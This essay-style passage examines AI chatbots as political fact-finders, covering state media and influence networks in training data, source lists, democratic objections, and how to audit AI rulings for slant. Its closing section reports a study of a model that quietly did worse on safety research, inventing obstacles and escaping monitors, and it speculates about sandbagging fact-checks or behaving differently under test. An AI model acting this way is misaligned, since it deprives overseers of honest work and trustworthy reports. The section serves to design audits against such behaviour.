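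Newer research suggests that the network matters less than its size implies, but that Russian sources in general matter more. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. The share that cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states depended heavily on the language of the question:

| Language | Answers citing such a source |
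|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

The Pravda network supplied only 1% of these citations. Most went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The citations were most common on well-documented topics, so a data void can't explain them. A simpler explanation is that questions in Russian tend to retrieve pages in Russian, many of which come from the Russian state. The citation rate also didn't rise as the election approached, as it might have if a campaign to influence the vote were behind it.

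The answers were generally factual, so a citation doesn't mean the chatbot repeated propaganda. But the answers rarely identified the source as state-owned. The study comes from a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, so a Russian-speaking voter who distrusts NATO would want to see which sources it counted as hostile.

Other campaigns may do better by hiding who is behind them. The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a group founded by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, says that of 3,000 answers, about one in six supported or amplified the group's claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them.

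### State media in training data

A government that controls its country's press can influence chatbots without a secret network, because developers will collect its newspapers as training data. The strongest evidence that this affects models comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026). They searched CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, for passages that matched material the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, only 1.64% of the Chinese total, but the share reached 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

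To test whether state-coordinated articles change a model's answers, researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on them. After 6,400 articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Text added at the end of training may affect a model more than the same text mixed into trillions of words, so the experiment shows that these articles can shift a model's answers, but not how much they affect a commercial model.

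Commercial models show the expected pattern. Nine raters compared answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also described a government more favourably in its own language where the press was less free, though Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. Censorship also removes criticism from private websites and forums, so the missing criticism may matter as much as the added praise.

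*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) matched web pages in two large collections of training data to a database of state media outlets and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. The database separates outlets whose content a government controls, such as Russia's RT, from independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC. Among state-media pages in English, the controlled outlets' share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

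Controlled outlets still supply a very small share of English-language web pages. That share rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%, while the share from all state media fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. Most of the recent change came from independent broadcasters blocking web crawlers, much as Ballotpedia did by accident. In smaller languages, the amounts are large enough to matter. State outlets supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and more than half of those pages came from controlled outlets.

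Li and colleagues also tested retrieval, using 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. When they gave models articles from one claimant's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claim, most strongly when the articles were in English for foreign readers. Hopefully, newer models resist this better than the four older ones they used.

### Citations, provenance and source lists

The simplest defence is to make a chatbot cite its sources, which Grok usually doesn't do in its quick replies on X. Citations help a reader who checks them, but they don't make the answer more accurate. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), which tested models on US election questions, found no clear relationship between their citation habits and their accuracy. It also found that no model, whatever it cited, affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time.

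Readers would learn more from a claim's provenance, a record of where it started and who is behind it, than from a link. Claude's answer about Volnoye was useful because it traced every report it had found to one ministry. Similar tracing would have shown the climate panel that its date for the vanishing glaciers came from a magazine interview. But provenance is hard to establish when a campaign hides its origin, and a chatbot that names the ministry still has to decide how much to trust it.

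Many people would therefore rather keep bad sources out. The EU blocked RT and Sputnik after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still give users access to sanctioned Russian outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Exclusion lists may also do less than their supporters hope. When GDI repeated some of its questions to Claude with 191 sites excluded, the number of answers featuring those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but about as many answers agreed with the false claims (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is small, but GDI had proposed exclusion lists as a possible solution, so it had little reason to play down their effect. The false claims may have persisted because other sites had already copied them.

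Using approved sources has not prevented errors either. Amazon told the Post that Alexa is designed to draw on established sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia for election answers, but it gave the wrong congressional district for more than one address in five. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information, and their chatbots still made significant errors.

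The more serious objection is that limiting a chatbot to a list of sources gives whoever writes the list the power to decide many disputes before anyone asks about them. Chua asks whether The Guardian is better than Fox News, and how anyone else could trust the answer. The effects of a list are also harder to notice and dispute than a bad verdict, because users can't see the articles that the chatbot never read.

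Even a careful source list contains decisions that one side will reject. The database that Li and colleagues used moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from "independent" to "controlled" in 2025. Applying the new label to older articles, as Li and colleagues did for consistency, also relabels what Voice of America published when the database still considered it independent. Anyone following a rule to trust official health agencies would have accepted the CDC's new page on autism. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model built for European languages, whose developers filtered Russian-language text by topic, including the war and LGBT rights. They argue that Russian law suppresses one side of both subjects, which is true and a good reason to correct the imbalance. But the dispute over LGBT rights is partly about values, and the developers chose what a balanced collection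 would look like.

Using every side's sources doesn't avoid the need to choose a source either. When Li and colleagues gave models state media from all the countries claiming a territory, the answers were more consistent across languages than when each question drew on one country's media, but they agreed with Wikipedia least often. The researchers had chosen Wikipedia as their standard for accuracy, which was also a choice of source.

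Chua suggests replacing the list with a published procedure. An AI would check when a site started, who works there, who links to it and how it corrects mistakes, and would keep a record others could audit. Somebody would still have to choose the checks, and propagandists would learn to pass them. But a new site could qualify, and a critic could identify exactly which step went wrong.

An AI fact-finder could also let the parties test its list of sources. Each side would submit the sources it trusts, and the AI would answer the question once with each side's sources and once with its own. If all three answers matched, the losing side could hardly blame the choice of sources. If they differed, the AI could show which documents changed the answer, and the parties could argue about those.

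## Arguments for and against giving AI this role in a democracy

A democracy might be wrong to rely on an AI even if both sides accepted its sources. Supporters hope that chatbots will give political opponents a common set of facts again. Critics reply that citizens have to reach a common understanding by arguing with each other, and that nobody has a duty to obey a machine just because it is right. Supporters and critics disagree more about AI that makes decisions than about AI that gives advice.

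### Why chatbots might bring people together

In January 2026 an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renée Good in her car. Elon Musk wrote on X that she had "tried to run people over". When somebody asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's own company, whether video of the shooting supported this, its answer contradicted Musk's claim. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews builds a theory on Grok's replies about the shooting. He argues that competing companies train their models on much the same text, so the models tend to describe an event similarly regardless of who owns them or who is asking. Matthews thinks that the printing press and social media made people's views of the world diverge, while American network television in the 1960s made them more alike, and he expects chatbots to have an effect more like television's.

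The philosopher Dan Williams makes a similar argument. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him calling LLMs a "technocratising force" because they return influence to experts. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago. Lippmann thought the modern world was too big for citizens to understand first-hand, so he wanted expert bodies to gather the facts and explain them.

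Matthews and Williams also see a commercial reason for chatbots to stay accurate, set out in Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026). A social network can earn as much from a popular falsehood as from a popular truth. But AI companies want to sell their models to law firms and banks, and no law firm will pay for a model that misreports case law. A company could try to build a model that is careful for business customers and tells other users what they want to hear, but it is hard to add political bias without making the model worse at the work businesses pay for.

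Chatbots may also be better than experts at changing minds. They answer as many follow-up questions as people want to ask, and people can concede a point in a private chat without embarrassment. Vox cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which believers in conspiracy theories revised their views after debating a chatbot, and the change lasted.

John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times used data from a large American election survey (Language Log, *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026) and found that chatbots, on average, moved hardline partisans on both sides away from extreme positions, even when the chatbots had information about a user's politics (The Living Library). The chatbots almost never agreed with claims that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the population as a whole.

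### Where this hope could fail

Matthews's main doubt is that chatbots can flatter their users, drifting over a long conversation towards whatever the user already believes. In rare cases, they have gone along with outright delusions. He suspects that this affects a minority of users and that the risk of paying damages will push companies to fix it, but he isn't sure. Vox adds that a company losing the competition for business customers might deliberately sell a chatbot that flatters users.

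Flattery would be particularly bad in a political dispute, because two opponents could each consult the same chatbot in private and come away believing it had ruled for them. An AI fact-finder can avoid this fairly easily by issuing one public finding to everyone, ignoring who asked and what they said earlier.

The argument that commercial pressure keeps AI accurate is weaker for contested political questions, because customers punish only the mistakes they can detect, and mistakes on these questions are the hardest to detect. A bank, for example, wouldn't notice if its model became vague about who won an election. Such changes are also easy to make. In 2025, xAI shifted Grok's political answers with a few sentences of new instructions.

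Chatbots may also draw people together on values, which gives conservatives a reason to object. The push Burn-Murdoch measured was towards the centre-left. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* describes how the journalist Kelsey Piper put the same 15 questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. All three tended to express liberal, secular values, even in languages whose speakers mostly don't share them. Someone could trust a chatbot's figures on crime and still not want it to shape a whole country's view of religion.

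A shared picture of the world can also be wrong. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the newsman Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the American South. A few years later the same opinions would have been acceptable. Networks could keep a view off the air because there were only three of them, and only a handful of companies make the leading chatbots. ChatGPT alone had about 900 million weekly users when The Argument's piece appeared. This concentration makes chatbots agree with each other, but it also gives anyone who wants to shape public opinion a reason to seek control of them.

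The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, predicts nearly the opposite of Williams, that AI will reduce the authority of experts. His example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted the drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 and answered criticism by citing his credentials. Both predictions could come true, which would be healthy. Chatbots could spread what experts have found while making it harder for any one expert to be trusted on credentials alone.

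### Why a right answer might not be enough

The philosopher John Dewey replied to Lippmann in the 1920s that a public forms when people who share a problem recognise it and act together, and that experts can't do this for them. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han apply Dewey's idea to AI. They object that AI researchers tend to imagine democracy as detached individuals reasoning towards the best answer. But people come to politics through parties, churches and movements, work out what they want by bargaining with allies and rivals, and accept a defeat because they expect a chance to win later.

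One example is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but they later had to include patients and donors' families, who disagreed with them about what was fair. The groups took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. An AI might have proposed the same formula in an afternoon, but patients who lost out under it would have had much less reason to accept it.

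This is a good argument against letting an AI choose how much a patient's age should count, but a poor one against letting it estimate how long a 60-year-old is likely to live with a new kidney, which bargaining cannot establish. The patients would still need a say in which facts to look up, because an AI that reported only years of life gained would favour the young before the bargaining began.

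The philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, raise an objection that applies more directly to verdicts when they ask what reason people have to accept an LLM's verdict that goes against them. Unlike the losers of an election, who can see how officials counted the votes, people who lose before an LLM can't inspect how it got from the inputs to the answer or rule out tampering, and they might get a different answer if they ran it again. Lazar and Manuali want procedures for settling conflicts to be "fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable", and doubt that LLMs will ever qualify.

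The argument concerns decisions between competing interests, and its comparison with voting doesn't carry over neatly to facts. A vote is a fair way to choose between two budgets because each citizen has an equal claim to a say. Showing that a vaccine is safe takes evidence, and an unaccountable source can still supply good evidence. For example, nobody can hold a thermometer accountable, but a parent who reads 39°C on it has good reason to believe that the child has a fever, especially if a second thermometer gives the same reading.

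Believing a finding and being bound by it need separate justifications. A school can trust a thermometer, for example, without being obliged to close because of its reading. People have reason to believe an AI's finding to the extent that they can check its work or its record. They have reason to treat the finding as settling the matter only if something with authority over them, such as a parliament or a contract they signed, has given it that role. Lazar and Manuali's objection is therefore strong against an AI adjudicator that nobody authorised and much weaker against an adviser. They would welcome LLMs in informal public debate, for example to argue with conspiracy theorists, but would keep them well away from formal decisions.

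### AI as an adviser to people who decide

In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) would allow LLMs into the formal process only at the start. He imagines an assembly of several hundred elected members working on a complicated law. They first consult LLMs in place of human experts, then debate and vote without any machine taking part.

The advantage he sees is mostly practical. Experts are scarce, busy and often hard to understand, and most members of an assembly have no team of their own. An LLM is available to every member at any hour and can explain the same study in several ways. Members could also think more independently if they explored the question in private before hearing the party line.

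Špecián worries less about invented facts than about accurate but selective answers that convey the developer's values without users noticing. He would train models specially for the job, under ground rules that citizens have approved. He would also compare several models, have them argue against each other, and ask for dissenting opinions alongside the main advice.

His argument that an assembly can cope with faulty advice may fail if members rely on the same AI. He expects debate to catch many of the errors and the rest to be mostly random, so that they cancel out when members vote. If 101 members each had an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if all 101 asked the same chatbot and believed it, the assembly would be right only when the chatbot was. Private consultations meant to make members more independent could leave them repeating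 one source. Using several models helps, but less than one would hope, because models share many of their errors.

An assembly does solve the problem of authority, because voters can remove its members. But a majority can reject a finding it dislikes. A parliament may reasonably raise the speed limit after hearing that more people will die as a result, but it should not be able to decide by vote that fewer will die. One solution is to publish the AI's finding before the vote and let members vote only on what to do. The public could then see when a majority had ignored the facts. It could also see what members had been told about the facts, which a single vote on policy, like that of Pamuk's citizen jury, doesn't reveal.

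### Rival national systems

These arguments assume that people in a dispute live in one country or at least use the same chatbots. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, expects governments to build national AI systems that give incompatible accounts of the world. Russia has begun drafting a law to ban Western chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Russian models censor questions about the war in Ukraine, and DeepSeek avoids sensitive questions about Chinese politics. Russia also sponsors an international network of fact-checkers, and the head of the state news agency TASS boasts that it uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent rather than proof of a working system.

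This is probably right, and so is Burn-Murdoch's finding that DeepSeek moved people's politics in much the same direction as the American models, though the two seem to conflict. A government has little reason to interfere with what its chatbot tells Americans about their own politics, but a strong reason to do so on subjects that affect its own power. Two national fact-finders could therefore agree on nearly everything and still contradict each other on almost every question that divides their countries, such as where COVID-19 came from.

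Asmolov proposes that AI show how different sides see an event instead of ruling on what is true. It would separate verifiable facts from contested interpretations and the assumptions behind them. He thinks authoritarian governments would find this approach harder to exploit, but he stresses that it is untested and doesn't make every claim equally valid.

Separating verified claims from contested ones is a good idea, but a system that does so probably wouldn't be much harder to exploit. Somebody still has to decide which claims belong in each category, and a government that can't prove its version often gains just by making the truth look uncertain. The CDC did this without AI when its new page on vaccines and autism treated a well-supported conclusion as contested.

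### Rules that would answer some of the objections

Some of the objections are about how chatbots work today, and a better procedure could address them. The rules below are for an AI that gives formal findings on political disputes, and would be excessive for a chatbot that helps with homework.

The people in the dispute should choose the model, or at least be able to reject one. For a national fact-finder, the government and the main opposition party might both have to approve the model. Small parties and independents would also want a say, which would make agreement harder. The law would need a fallback in case they never agree, such as using one model from each side's list and publishing both findings.

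Each side should also be able to ask the AI its own version of the question, since answering extra questions takes an AI very little time. If the answers differ, readers learn that the dispute is partly about which question to ask.

Lazar and Manuali object that nobody can reproduce an LLM's verdict. The operator can partly fix this by keeping an exact copy of the model that made the ruling, along with its instructions and the documents it read. Anyone could then run the case again. If 97 runs out of 100 gave the same finding, chance played little part in it. If only 55 did, the operator should report that the evidence was too close to call. Reruns show whether the published answer was typical, but they don't explain how the model reached it.

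To stop a party from testing its arguments on a copy of the AI judge, the operator could lock the model version in advance, keep it private until both sides have filed their evidence, and release it after the ruling.

An AI fact-finder should publish reasons that critics can check, such as documents, calculations and the point at which the evidence became decisive. A fluent account of the model's thinking is much less useful, because a model can describe a biased search as impartial.

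Those who lose a ruling should be able to appeal to a panel of people. This meets part of the complaint about accountability, since someone can then be held responsible, but it takes a lot of work. If the AI makes 10,000 rulings a year and a tenth are appealed, a panel that hears five appeals a day needs 200 working days. Appeals can also introduce bias. Suppose the AI makes 250 mistakes against each of two parties, and the panel corrects every mistake it hears. If the richer party appeals 80% of the mistakes against it and the poorer party appeals 20%, 50 mistakes remain against the richer party and 200 against the poorer one. Public funding for appeals would help, and so would having the panel look for mistakes that nobody has appealed.

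### What an outside audit can find

Lazar and Manuali think a machine should meet a higher standard than the people who do similar work now. Different people's biases tend to cancel out, they argue, but one model can repeat the same bias in every case it handles. An accuracy score can't show whether this has happened. Suppose two AI systems each make 10,000 rulings on disputes between party A and party B, and each is right 95% of the time:

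| | Even-handed AI | Slanted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rulings | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong rulings that hurt party A | 250 | 450 |
| Wrong rulings that hurt party B | 250 | 50 |
| Errors to expect in a random check of 400 rulings | 10 against A, 10 against B | 18 against A, 2 against B |

This kind of slant is a realistic worry. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMs consistently changed the direction of posts on contested topics, even when told to keep the original meaning. In the study's simulations, these small changes built up across a social network and gradually influenced opinion.

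Checking 400 random rulings gives only a rough idea of the error rate. With a true rate of 5%, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.021

or about two percentage points either way. An auditor who finds 20 errors can therefore say only that somewhere between about 300 and 700 of the 10,000 rulings are wrong.

Checking the same 400 rulings would easily expose the slanted AI in the table, because an even-handed system would produce a split of 18 to 2 or worse only about once in 2,500 audits. The audit would probably miss a milder slant. If the 500 errors fell 300 against A and 200 against B, the auditor would expect to find about 12 against A and 8 against B, and an even-handed AI would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the milder slant, the auditor would have to check nearly 4,000 rulings.

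An uneven split of errors between parties also doesn't prove slant. Suppose every error is the rejection of a true claim, and that 9,000 of the rulings are about party A's claims and 1,000 are about party B's. An AI that wrongly rejects 5% of each party's claims will make 450 errors against A and 50 against B, even though it treats them alike. Auditors need to know how many rulings were about each party's claims, as well as how many were wrong.

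The auditors make mistakes too. If they misjudge 5% of rulings at random, they will spot 475 of the AI's 500 errors, but they will also mark 475 of its 9,500 correct rulings as wrong, so half of the errors they report will be false alarms. If the auditors lean towards one party, the false alarms will lean the same way and make a fair AI look biased. It would help to have auditors trusted by each party check every ruling separately, and to count an error only when they agree. This would miss some real errors, but the ones it found would be hard to dismiss.

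### When a model does worse work without saying so

Audits of rulings also assume that the AI tried equally hard on each case. OpenAI's report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) shows that this isn't safe to assume. Staff had seen the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as making AI more capable. The model didn't tell anyone that it was doing less, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

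The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for its results, but the company didn't find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so a clean audit of one version is weak evidence that the next version will be clean too.

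If a model judged that a claim might have bad consequences, it could search less thoroughly for supporting evidence and then report that the evidence was insufficient. Nobody has shown that a model does this when it checks political facts, but it would be very hard to notice if one did. Each document it cited would be real and each sentence accurate. A critic who checked the ruling against the file would find nothing wrong, because the file would not include the evidence the model had missed.

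To test whether an AI fact-finder works less hard on claims that favour one party, auditors can compare its effort as well as its verdicts. They could take pairs of claims that are equally hard to check, one favouring each party, and place a document that settles each claim in the archive the AI searches. Then they could count how often it finds the documents for each side. The AI shouldn't be able to tell these cases from ordinary ones, since a model that works less hard on some tasks might also work harder when it recognises a test.
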